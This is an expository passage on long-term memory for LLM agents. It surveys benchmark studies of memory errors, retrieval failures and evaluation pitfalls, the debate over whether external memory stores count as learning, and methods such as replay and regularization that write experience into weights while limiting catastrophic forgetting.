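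It is hard to tell from a wrong answer which step failed. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 467 wrong answers from an assistant that remembers conversations with text and images. They replaced the output of one step at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer came out right. Of the 394 failures they could trace this way, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing entries and 10% in updating them. In the other 38%, the model had the evidence it needed and still answered wrongly. The assistant used a single small model (4 billion weights) for nearly every step, so the proportions may differ for a stronger one.

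### Omissions and distortions

In the data pipeline example, Monday's entry might record only that the nightly job moved to 02:15. A search on Thursday then couldn't find the time the backup ends, because the buffer wouldn't contain it. A distortion can be worse than an omission. Suppose the summary lists 02:00 as the time the backup starts instead of ends. An agent that knows the nightly job takes 40 minutes would conclude that 01:15 is a good time to start it, since the job would finish before 02:00.

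Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured how often memory systems make such mistakes. They generated long conversations for 20 simulated users, about 160,000 tokens per user, and marked some 15,000 facts that a system should save. They used GPT-4o to grade the results.

| System | Facts saved | Accuracy of saved entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
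| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 55% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 35% |

Zep has two empty cells because its interface doesn't list what it saved from a session. MemOS scored highest, but that result calls for some caution because several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops it. Even MemOS missed a quarter of the facts.

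MemOS also saved about 72,000 entries, nearly five times the number of marked facts, and saving so much let in more errors. In the test, the simulated assistant sometimes mentioned false details that the user didn't confirm. MemOS kept only 45% of these out of its store, while Memobase, which saved the fewest real facts, kept out 81%. In one example, the assistant recalls that Linda and Mark supported the user, and the user replies by talking about Linda and Joseph. The system still records Mark as a supporter, storing the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user.

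Most failed updates were omissions. Mem0 made a wrong change in fewer than 1% of cases but missed 74% of the updates, mainly because it had never saved the old fact. When the researchers padded each history to a million tokens with irrelevant conversation, Mem0 saved only 3% of the facts.

A system can also delete an entry it will need later. The entry can be recovered if a transcript or other copy remains, although *MemTrace* (2026), which classifies errors in memory systems, treats the loss as irreversible.

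### An entry in third place

Suppose the buffer holds the same four notes as before, including the correct backup rule, and the program again retrieves two. This time the colleague asks, "Can the nightly sales job start an hour earlier?" The embedding of this request might be (2, 3, 0), where the numbers measure how much the request concerns sales reporting, scheduling and the database, in that order.

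| Entry | Cosine with the reworded request |
|---|---|
| The sales team goes through the figures at its morning meeting. | 0.92 |
| The nightly job now starts at 02:15 instead of 01:30. | 0.79 |
| The nightly job must not start before the backup ends at 02:00. | 0.69 |
| The sales figures now come with a breakdown by region. | 0.53 |

The decisive entry comes third, so the program leaves it out. The agent may then do worse than it would with no memory, because it reads that the job used to start at 01:30, which makes 01:15 look like a small change to an old schedule.

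Retrieving three entries would fix this case, but a buffer with thousands of entries will have many that nearly match the query, and each extra entry retrieved gives the model more to confuse. Rajesh and colleagues asked several systems for every place and date at which a character named Carter Stewart had spoken at a scientific conference. The graph-based system HippoRAG 2 retrieved both relevant chapters in full, along with many others, and the model then listed three wrong locations.

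### Entries that the model ignores

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether retrieved entries had any effect, which is to have the same model answer each question once with the entries and once without them. If the answer is worse with the entries, the memory did harm. If the answer is no better or worse, the model counts as having ignored the memory. This second label is a little harsh, because the model may not have needed the entries to answer.

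Wang (2026) claims in *Nautilus Compass* that coding agents often retrieve a user's standing rule, such as to verify work before reporting success, and then don't follow it. Wang's company develops a tool for detecting this, so the claim needs independent support. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) offer some support from a different setting in *REMem*. They examined 100 wrong answers from their own memory system. In 18, the model said that no information was available although the evidence was in its context. In another 46, it found the right topic but picked the wrong detail. For example, when asked for one person's favorite video game, it named Catan, which was only one of that person's interests.

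### A divorce in every answer

Users complain about chatbots bringing up memories where they don't belong. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a future trip. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule, and again when he vented about a frustrating day at work. It also brought up his wish to lose weight when he was looking for restaurants on vacation.

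Both facts were true, so these are not storage errors in the usual sense, but the context seems to have been lost. An entry such as "is divorced" omits that he mentioned the divorce to correct a travel plan, and "wants to lose weight" omits whether the goal applies on vacation. The article doesn't show the stored entries, however, and keeping the context might not have been enough, because a model could have a full record of why he mentioned the divorce and still bring it up too often.

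The article also describes two plausible but hypothetical errors. In one, a parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and weeks later gets productivity advice for someone with attention difficulties, because the stored entry no longer records whom the information was about. In a similar hypothetical example from Google, its software infers from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that he loves golf, when he was only there for his son.

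In another example, a user tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and keeps getting meal plans for a runner. Either the stored memory has lost its date or the model hasn't taken the date into account. OpenAI's background rewriting can change a memory of a trip to the past tense once the trip is over, but it can't infer an injury that nobody mentioned. A cautious assistant could still ask whether a six-month-old training plan is current.

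The agent's backup rule could go wrong in the same ways. If the entry doesn't say which database it covers, the agent may apply the rule to a second database whose backup ends at 23:00.

### Small error rates multiply

For a stored fact to help, the software has to save it correctly, the search has to find it, and the model has to use it properly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving succeeds 90% of the time, retrieval succeeds for 80% of the facts saved, and the model makes proper use of 90% of what it receives. The chance that all three succeed is

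0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

The system fails on about one question in three, even though each of its parts works at least 80% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise its accuracy only to 81%.

Tasks that need several entries are less likely to succeed. If an agent needs two entries, and the system saves and finds each one independently, the chance of success falls to (0.9 × 0.8)² × 0.9 ≈ 0.47. With three entries, it falls to about 0.34. In practice the failures are not independent, since one bad summary can corrupt several facts at once. Duplicate entries raise the chance of success, because the search only has to find one of them.

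Jiang, Liao and colleagues tested how errors spread by planting known mistakes in accurate records. For comparison, they ran the same conversations with edits that only reordered sentences. After the planted mistakes, 267 answers became wrong, and restoring the correct fact in the final memory fixed 209 of them. Nearly all the rest were chance changes or also occurred with the reordering edits. The planted mistakes did the most damage when no other record held the fact.

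An answer based on an incorrect record can look well supported. In one example, an assistant had labeled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photos of frangipani, it returned the wallflower and cited the record as evidence. The same record can mislead the model again whenever a search returns it. More generally, any false or hostile text saved by a system can affect later sessions.

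### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval test

Researchers usually compare memory systems on two sets of questions about long chats. One of them, LoCoMo, is based on ten invented conversations, each spread over up to 35 sessions. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) describes its five types of question. Some need a single fact, some combine several, some depend on dates, and some require knowledge of the world. The last type, which makes up 446 of the 1,986 questions, asks about things the conversation never mentions, and the system should reply that it has no information.

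LongMemEval gives each of its 500 questions a separate chat history. Each history has roughly 50 sessions and about 103,000 tokens in the shorter version, and more than a million tokens in the longer one. The questions cover facts stated by the user or the assistant, preferences, changes over time, dates, and information from several sessions. LoCoMo doesn't test changed facts, so it would miss an agent that still outputs 02:00 as the end time of a backup after someone has rescheduled it.

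LoCoMo and LongMemEval are both easier than their length suggests. Shu and colleagues report that only 14.2% of LoCoMo's questions need information from more than one session, and that most LongMemEval tasks only require finding the right passage. A whole LoCoMo conversation is only about 26,000 tokens, so a current model can read all of it at once.

### When full context or plain search is enough

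Shu and colleagues' REMem system saves dated one-sentence summaries of events, along with facts that can have start and end times. It keeps contradictory entries instead of overwriting them. One version searches once, while the other lets a model search in several rounds, filter by date and follow links between entries.

The researchers compared it with other methods, all using GPT-4.1 mini. They added REALTALK, which consists of real chats between people, and two tests of reasoning about dates and the order of events, Complex-TR and Test of Time. Graphiti is the open-source graph software behind Zep. These are the percentages of correct answers:

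| Method | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in context | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Plain similarity search | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 | 78.8 | – |
| Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | – |
| REMem, one search | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, several searches | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

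Jiang and colleagues, in the survey that supplied the memory equation, recommend reporting the difference between a memory system and the same model with everything in its context:

Δ = score with memory − score with full context

For the better version of REMem, Δ is 0.8 points on LoCoMo and 0.2 on REALTALK, both within the margin of error, but 13.4 points on Test of Time. The elaborate search therefore helps a lot with reasoning about time. On conversations, the main advantage is that the one-search version reads about 900 tokens per question instead of 26,000.

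Mem0 has a Δ of −27 on LoCoMo and does worse than plain similarity search on every test that included it. Shu and colleagues found that Mem0 extracted many statements and then discarded most of them. They tested the open-source versions of Mem0 and Graphiti, so the companies' paid services may do better.

A model given exactly the messages that contained the answer got 81% of LoCoMo questions right, so perfect retrieval would not solve the benchmark. Systems also have trouble detecting when they lack an answer. Mem0 declined to answer only 8% of the unanswerable questions. Graphiti declined 84% of them, but most of its refusals were for questions that did have answers. REMem was better balanced but still answered 43% of the unanswerable questions.

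Terranova and colleagues also found that a simple search can outperform a more complex memory store. With GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, retrieving ten messages by similarity did better than A-Mem's linked notes on all five question types and used about 650 tokens per question, against 3,500. The two methods used different embedding models, which may explain part of the performance gap. Compared with giving the model the full conversation, the simple search did worse on single facts and world knowledge, better on questions that combine facts, and much better on unanswerable questions (84% against 53%).

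### Many events in a long book

The invented books by Huet and colleagues are a harder test because many questions ask for every matching event. Rajesh and colleagues used them to test their generative semantic workspace. For each passage, a language model lists the people and organizations involved, their roles and current states, what they did, and when and where. It also lists questions that later passages might answer, such as when an arrested suspect's trial will take place. A second step merges these notes into a running record. For instance, if the narrator attends Carter Stewart's talk, the date and place are recorded for Stewart too, although the text gives them only for the narrator.

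To answer a question, the program matches the names in it against the record, collects a short summary for each match and passes the most relevant ones to GPT-4o. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | 200 chapters, one matching event | 200 chapters, six or more | 200 chapters, all questions | 2,000 chapters, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book in context | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.63 | – |
| Plain similarity search | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
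| HippoRAG 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GraphRAG | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| LightRAG | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Generative semantic workspace | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For questions about a single event, the workspace is hardly better than a plain search or even using the whole book. Its advantage comes from questions with many answers. It uses about 3,600 tokens per question, compared with 8,800 for the plain search. Overall, the plain search beats the three other graph systems at both lengths.

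Matching names suits a benchmark whose questions mention a person or place. Thursday's request for earlier sales figures mentions neither the backup nor the database, so the workspace might fail to retrieve the rule for much the same reason the similarity search did.

### Questions about an agent's own play

Someone other than the tested model wrote the history in all these tests. In *EMemBench*, an agent instead plays a game and then answers roughly 80 questions about that run, such as what it did four steps before a certain action. The software computes the correct answers from the game's records.

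On text games, GPT-5.1 answered 49.7% of the questions correctly with its log in the context, 49.9% with A-Mem, 48.8% with LangMem and 36.3% with Mem0. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, gained more from A-Mem, rising from 44.9% to 51.9%. With A-Mem, GPT-5.1's accuracy on single-step recall questions fell from 77% to 51%, but it rejected 73% of questions about events that never happened, up from 47%. Each system played its own game and so faced different questions, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

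Eleven people played the text games too. They answered 23% of the questions from memory and 66% when they could consult the log, so many of the questions require more detail than a person would normally retain.

The games also show that a good result on LoCoMo may not carry over to an agent. With models from the Qwen family, external memory improved accuracy on LoCoMo's questions about time by 17 to 35 points. In the games, the same methods lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points. The researchers attribute this to the fact that LoCoMo's dates can be looked up in the dialogue, while compressed notes blur the order of individual steps. The data pipeline agent needs both kinds of information, since it has to know when the backup ends and which of its actions came before the successful run.

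### How much depends on the measurement

Some apparent memory errors are errors in the test. *MemTrace* lists two kinds, wrong reference answers and acceptable answers rejected by the language model that grades them. Shu and colleagues compared their automatic judge's grades with a person's on 100 LoCoMo answers and found that the judge had accepted five wrong answers and rejected two correct ones.

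In their survey, Jiang and colleagues scored six memory systems on LoCoMo using F1 and a language model judge. F1 here counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it penalizes correct paraphrases. The judge graded meaning, using three different sets of instructions. A-Mem got 0.12 on F1 and about 0.5 from the judge. The ranking changed less than the scores did, with only neighboring systems changing places. Nemori came first under the instructions from its own paper, while MAGMA came first under the other two sets. Some of the survey's researchers also developed MAGMA, so outsiders should repeat the comparison.

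The base model made a larger difference. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, Nemori's score dropped from 0.78 to 0.45 and SimpleMem's from 0.29 to 0.10. Part of the problem was in writing memories to the store. Nemori requires the model to write records in a strict format, and the share with format errors rose from 18% to 30%. The software can repair many of these errors, but when it can't, the agent may keep chatting fluently while its memory deteriorates.

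Elaborate memory also takes time and money. Answering with the full conversation in context took 1.7 seconds on average. Most of the memory systems were somewhat faster, but MemoryOS, which moves information between several levels of storage, took 32 seconds. A-Mem took 15 hours to build its store. Nemori used 7 million tokens to build its own, about as many as answering 270 LoCoMo questions with the full conversation in context.

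## Whether a growing store of records counts as learning

Benchmarks such as LoCoMo measure whether a system can find and use what it saved, not whether an agent gets better at its job, which is what people usually mean by learning from experience. After a year of night-time failures, the agent with the data pipeline might have several hundred notes about backups, locked tables and clashing jobs, but its weights would be the same as when it started. *Memento-Skills*, which describes an agent with a store of this kind, calls the process continual learning. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, consider that label a category error.

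### The argument that a store is only a memo

The argument has four premises:

1. Anything that changes an agent's output changes either the model's lasting adaptive state or its context. Adaptive state means the weights, a trained policy, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to the model.
2. External memory buffers work through the context. The store grows, but the weights after t sessions are still the original ones: θ_t = θ₀.
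3. Whatever the agent acquired is therefore available only when a program puts the entry into the context.
4. Internalized learning leaves an ability that works without the record it came from.

A growing store is therefore not internalized learning, however useful it is. Xu and colleagues compare a person who wrote a lesson in a diary with one who absorbed it. The person with the diary benefits only if she thinks to look the lesson up.

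Xu and colleagues also cite a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by the principle involved, such as conservation of energy. More notes would not have made the novices sort like experts. Xu and colleagues call an agent that starts every session with the same weights a "frozen novice". They accept buffers as engineering, and say retrieval was the right choice for products because people can inspect and delete the entries.

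The claim so far is about definitions, and it would hold even if an agent with good notes outperformed every retrained model. Xu and colleagues also make a claim about performance, which only measurement can settle. They argue that in some kinds of work, a frozen agent needs far more experience than a model that trains on its experience.

The definitional claim is right about the model but less decisive than it seems, because losing an ability when something is withheld doesn't by itself distinguish weights from notes. An adapter counts as adaptive state, yet it is also a file, and the model loses the ability if the operator removes it. In practice, an adapter affects every answer without a search, whereas a program has to find a note and the model has to read it. On Thursday, for example, the buffer held the backup rule, but the search ranked it last.

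Ordinary usage doesn't favor the narrow definition either. People say that an airline learned from an accident when it changed its checklists, even if every pilot from that time has since retired. In the same sense, an agent as a whole can learn even if its model does not.

### How many examples a store needs

The performance claim rests on a theorem about combinations. Suppose the company has k nightly jobs, and the agent must judge, for any of the N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, whether the two jobs can run at the same time. Whenever two jobs run together, the agent saves what happened.

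The theorem grants that the agent is always right about a pair in its store. For any other pair, the frozen model has to reason from the examples it retrieves, and the theorem assumes that its accuracy is then at most ᾱ. With n different pairs stored, accuracy over all pairs is at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the agent therefore needs

n ≥ ((1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)) × k(k − 1)/2

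With 100 jobs there are 4,950 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.6 and the target is 0.95, the agent must have stored 0.35/0.4 = 0.875 of those pairs, or about 4,332 examples. With 200 jobs it needs about 17,400, four times as many.

A suitable learner that changes its weights can do with

n ≈ (d × ln(1/δ) + ln(1/β)) / δ

examples, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. Here β is the accepted risk that training fails, and d measures how complex the family of possible rules is. If two jobs clash whenever they write to the same table, the results follow a rule, and a learner that picks it up can judge pairs it has never seen. With δ and β both 0.05, the formula gives about 120 examples for d = 1 and 660 for d = 10.

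Xu and colleagues point out that weights also have the advantage when d grows in proportion to k. This is true once k is large enough, but for d = 100 the formula gives about 6,050 examples, more than the number of pairs that exist, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at this size.

### When the theorem says nothing

The required number of examples depends heavily on ᾱ. These are the figures for 100 jobs and a target of 95%:

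| Accuracy on pairs not in the store | Stored examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4,332 |
| 0.80 | 3,713 |
| 0.90 | 2,475 |
| 0.94 | 825 |
| 0.95 or more | none |

In the last row, the frozen model already meets the target on pairs it has never seen, so it doesn't need to store any. Xu and colleagues say the theorem "abstains" there and that a store may be all the agent needs.

One good note could put the agent in that row. If the agent works out and saves the rule "Two jobs clash if they write to the same table", a frozen model given that sentence and a list of tables can judge all 4,950 pairs. The theorem allows for this because ᾱ covers everything the frozen system can do with its context, including reading a rule. Applying the theorem to a particular model and job therefore requires measuring ᾱ for them.

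The paper's worked example shows how easily the gap can close. Each concept is a number, and combining a and b gives the remainder of a × b + c after division by a prime p, where c is a secret constant. A single example reveals c, so a suitable learner needs very few examples, while an agent that can't infer the rule needs a number of examples that grows with k². Xu and colleagues assume that frozen models are bad at this arithmetic, but an agent that can run code could compute c from a single example and write it down.

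If the results follow no rule, neither a frozen model nor a retrained one can do better than guess at unseen pairs. The theorem matters for rules that training can pick up but a frozen model can't work out from examples or notes. Xu and colleagues suggest drug interactions, legal precedents and the failure of materials under load. These are plausible candidates, though the paper only describes them.

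The comparison also favors training, because the formula for the weights assumes a learner that searches the right family of rules, and ordinary training of a language model may not do that. When Pink, Vo and colleagues trained two small models on whole novels, neither model could then report the order of the passages.

### Whether reading examples is a kind of training

A common objection is that a frozen model already learns rules from its context. Xu and colleagues consider a strong version of this objection, in which in-context learning acts like gradient descent, the method used to train the weights. This version is based on 2023 papers by Akyürek and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues.

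The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose a program should predict a number y from a list of numbers x, using a list of weights w and the prediction w · x. It starts with w = 0 and takes one training step of size η on the examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), using half the squared error as its measure of failure. The new weights are

w = η × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

and the prediction for a new x is

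w · x = η × (y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x))

An attention head computes the same sum if its keys are the x's, its values are the y's, and it weights the values by its raw scores instead of by shares. Its output then matches that of a program that has trained for one step, although nothing has stored w.

The match is less exact for large models, which use ordinary attention and many layers. Xu and colleagues reply that such an update is temporary anyway, and that the ability disappears when the examples are removed. This is correct and supports their definition, but it also blurs the contrast between reading and learning, because an agent that rereads its notes every morning may be training briefly each time and then losing the result.

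They answer the argument from longer context windows similarly. A longer window can hold more examples and so raise ᾱ, perhaps to the target. But it doesn't change the weights, and if ᾱ stays below the target, the agent still has to store most of the pairs.

### Frozen agents that got better

Agents with frozen weights have improved with experience in several experiments. *Reflexion* (2023) turns the result of each attempt, which may be only pass or fail, into a written summary and adds it to the context for the next attempt. Its agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of decision-making tasks, after 12 rounds. The gain was 20% on questions that require several Wikipedia passages and up to 11% on programming problems. Because the agent retries the same problems, these figures mostly show that notes help with tasks it has already failed.

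*Voyager* (2023) provides better evidence of transfer. Its agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a building game. When the agent worked out how to do something, such as mining, it saved the code in a library, and it could later combine saved skills into more complex ones. According to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the agent advanced through the game's technologies 15.3 times faster than the systems it was compared with. It could also use its library on unfamiliar tasks in a new world. The model's weights did not change during any of this. Xu and colleagues reply that the skills are in the context, while the ability to combine them comes from the weights.

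*Memento-Skills* develops the same idea with a frozen Gemini-3.1-Flash. Each skill is a folder with instructions and code. When the agent gets a training question wrong, a language model reads the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. The software keeps the change only if the new version passes an automatically generated test. If a skill keeps failing, the system replaces it or writes a new one. The comparison system could retrieve and use skills but not rewrite them.

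| | GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in eight subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Skills after training, from 5 at the start | 41 | 235 |
| Test accuracy without rewriting | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test accuracy with rewriting | 66.0% | 38.7% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, rewriting added about 70 correct answers to questions the agent had never seen. A skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. The GAIA result is much weaker. The difference was nine questions, so chance could explain much of it, and the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training because no test question was similar enough.

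This is real improvement on new problems with θ fixed, at least within subjects the agent has practiced. But the feedback was unusually good, because the judge that graded each training attempt had the correct answer. The data pipeline agent finds out that a job failed but isn't given the correct schedule.

Retrieval can also be trained. *Memento-Skills* trains a small embedding model to select the skill that will work rather than the one whose description is most similar to the request. On 140 artificial requests, it ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, compared with 54% for an untrained embedding model. In a test of whole tasks, success rose only from 79% to 80%. Xu and colleagues count a search policy that keeps training on the agent's own experience as adaptive state, so by their definition the system is learning. Their position is consistent, but it implies that an agent can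 learn even in the strict sense while its language model stays frozen.

### Reflections stored in weights

Xu and colleagues cite *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as the most direct evidence that weights work better than an external store. *ParamMem* starts from the finding that agents tend to write much the same reflection after each failure. Across five sets of problems, agents with more varied reflections scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.76.

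To get more variety, the researchers trained an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For programming, the training data was about 8,200 problems, each with likely mistakes and faulty code written by GPT-4o-mini. The adapted model suggests what might go wrong with a new programming problem. For questions that combine several facts, it breaks the question into parts.

These are the percentages of problems solved with the same Llama model as the agent. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, MATH has competition problems, and the last two columns show results on questions that combine several facts.

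| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 59.2 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| Reflexion | 76.2 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| Varied reflections and retrieved solutions to similar problems | 79.6 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 80.3 |
| Reflexion and the trained module | 82.9 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 78.3 | 88.7 |

The trained module did better than the retrieved solutions on four of the five sets. On MATH, the retrieved solutions did better by five points, and a system with both reached 75.5%. Yao and colleagues suggest that seeing how similar problems were solved is especially useful in mathematics.

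The experiment doesn't quite test what Xu and colleagues need. The module supplements the written reflections instead of replacing them, and the agent itself is frozen and reads the module's suggestions as text in its context. The module also didn't learn from the agent's own work, since the researchers prepared its training data beforehand, mostly with a different model. When the Llama model generated the data itself, the HumanEval score fell to 78.0%, slightly below the score of the system with retrieved solutions.

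Xu and colleagues also write that the advantage of weights grows on question types held out of training. The table is poor evidence for that, because the training problems for MATH and for both question-answering sets came from the training portions of the same benchmarks.

The advantage was also less consistent with larger models. With a 70-billion-weight Llama as the agent, retrieved solutions gave 92.7% on HumanEval and the trained module gave 92.1%. Adding the module to retrieval raised HumanEval from 92.7% to 95.0% and HotpotQA from 80.0% to 89.7%, but it also roughly doubled the amount of text the agent had to read.

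### What saved episodes add to trained weights

A model trained on an experience can also fail to learn something that a record of the experience would have supplied. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, discuss an old finding that rats can learn things that are of no use to them at the time. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were later returned hungry, they ran straight to the food.

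The researchers tested whether language models do the same, using thousands of invented codebooks that each map 40 input symbols to code symbols. They trained small models from scratch on the definitions and on examples of encoded messages, but for some codebooks they left certain symbols out of the messages. Afterwards, the models could recite the definitions of the omitted symbols, so the information was in their weights. They could also encode those symbols when the definition was in the context, but almost never did so correctly without it.

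Models had the same trouble with reversed facts. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught, but may be unable to say who taught Aristotle. If the data pipeline agent trained on the sentence "The backup blocks the nightly job", it might be unable to say what the nightly job has to wait for. It could answer easily if the sentence were in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained models that received old training documents in their context, at least one of them relevant. These models did well on both the codebooks and the reversals. Irrelevant documents didn't help much, so the benefit did not come just from having more text.

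Retrieval helped less when training included no documents that showed how to use information from earlier in the same document. Accuracy was then only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right document supplied. In a maze task, retrieval helped agents reach objects that had never been their goal, but they still did much worse than with familiar goals. The researchers also made sure the relevant episode was always supplied, which no search can guarantee for a real agent.

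These results are evidence against ranking weights above records in general. What a model learns in training is partly tied to the kind of question it practiced, whereas a saved episode can answer a question nobody foresaw. Developers could add reversed versions of every fact to the training data, but they would have to guess which versions will matter. Xu and colleagues treat perfect retrieval as a case in which ᾱ approaches 1 and their theorem stops applying. They too recommend using both weights and records, which fits the theory of fast and slow learning systems in the brain.

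### Good notes or years of practice

None of these experiments covers the kind of learning that takes a person years, and forum writers disagree about whether notes could replace it. Some skeptics point out that language models get most of their abilities by imitating text. Suppose a model trains on the games of a chess program that begins with random moves and improves over a million games by adjusting its weights. The model may learn to play as the program did at various stages. To keep improving beyond the last recorded game with its own weights frozen, it would have to carry out the program's whole learning process within its computation. The skeptics accept that a fixed network can imitate a few steps of training, but not millions.

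By the same reasoning, a model might imitate a person who has just spent a month on a new subject, but not that person's years of work developing a new field. The argument is strongest against a model that has only imitated text and works within one context. It is weaker against an agent that stores useful results, or a model trained by rewarding success instead of imitation.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that notes, long context windows and regular model releases can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context and detailed documentation to look up later. The essay supposes a window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a new model with better general abilities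 from ordinary training may be available to compress the notes. If the memories grow by only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

This calculation measures capacity, not how well a model would use half a million tokens of notes. The essay concedes that current models are not very good at writing or using notes, and sketches a way to train them. A model would finish a task and write its notes, then new copies would attempt other tasks with those notes, and the reward would depend on how all of them did, with a penalty for length. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the original and 10% quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. The author has not tested the idea.

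One commenter objects that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but not how to play like the best humans, because some skills can't usefully be written down. The author replies that a model can play an invented game from its rules, record its mistakes and play better the next time. Both may be right, since a model can improve by avoiding recorded mistakes without necessarily becoming a master. For the data pipeline, written rules will probably help a lot, because much of what the agent needs is facts like the time the backup ends. Notes are less likely to be enough for a job that depends on judgment built up over thousands of cases.

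Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would address this more directly. An agent would work in one field for many sessions, meeting each concept only in isolation, and would then be tested on new combinations of those concepts. The researchers would compare four versions of the same model: one that retrieves past episodes, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains on its experience, and one that does both. All four would get the same number of examples and the same budget for computation, text and storage. If a frozen version consistently matched the trained one in some field, the performance claim would be false there.

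Xu and colleagues did not run this comparison on a frontier model. Their theorem gives a condition under which notes would fall short, but it does not show how often real work meets that condition. Someone would have to run the comparison to find out. A fair test would also need a reliable way to train a large model on its own experience, which Xu and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

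## Methods that write experience into the weights

The simplest way to train a model on its own experience would be for the operator to run some training steps on the day's transcript each night, changing the weights slightly. If this worked on Monday's transcript, the agent could answer a question on Thursday about when the backup ends without looking it up. But training on something new tends to damage what the model had already learned.

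### What a new lesson overwrites

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a chapter on "catastrophic interference" that *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) cites. Modern language models are at least as prone to it as the tiny networks of that time, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mechanism as an equation. If L_B measures the model's errors on the new material, one training step is

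θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L_B(θ_t)

When a model is trained only on new material, the loss being minimized doesn't include L_A, the error on the old material. Training adjusts each weight to suit the new material, even if the old material depended on that weight, so L_A can rise sharply.

Suppose a toy model predicts the hour a backup ends by adding a weight for the word "backup" to a weight for the database's name. The weights for "backup" and "sales" are both 1, so the model correctly predicts 2, or 02:00, for the sales database. The company then adds an archive whose backup ends at 05:00. The weight for "archive" starts at 0, so the model first predicts 1, which is 4 too low. Training on this example splits the correction equally between the two weights, raising "backup" to 3 and "archive" to 2. The model now predicts the archive's time correctly, but it predicts 3 + 1 = 4 for the sales database,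 even though the new example didn't mention sales.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes the usual remedies. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, alternating between the two backups leads to weights of about 2.33 for "backup", −0.33 for "sales" and 2.67 for "archive", which give the correct time for both. Regularization limits changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on. If the weight for "backup" can't change, the weight for "archive" has to rise to 4, which also makes both answers correct. Other methods add new weights for new skills. Replay is the most direct remedy, but a company adapting someone else's model often lacks the original training data.

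*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that part of the damage is avoidable. By freezing different parts of several models during training, the researchers found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. The standard training algorithm, Adam, probably contributes to this. It changes a weight by

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant. At each position in a text, training lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next, so an absent token gets a tiny, steady push. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is 99% of η, about as large as for a weight whose gradient is 10,000 times bigger. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the first weight's step falls to 1% of η, while the second weight still gets 99%.

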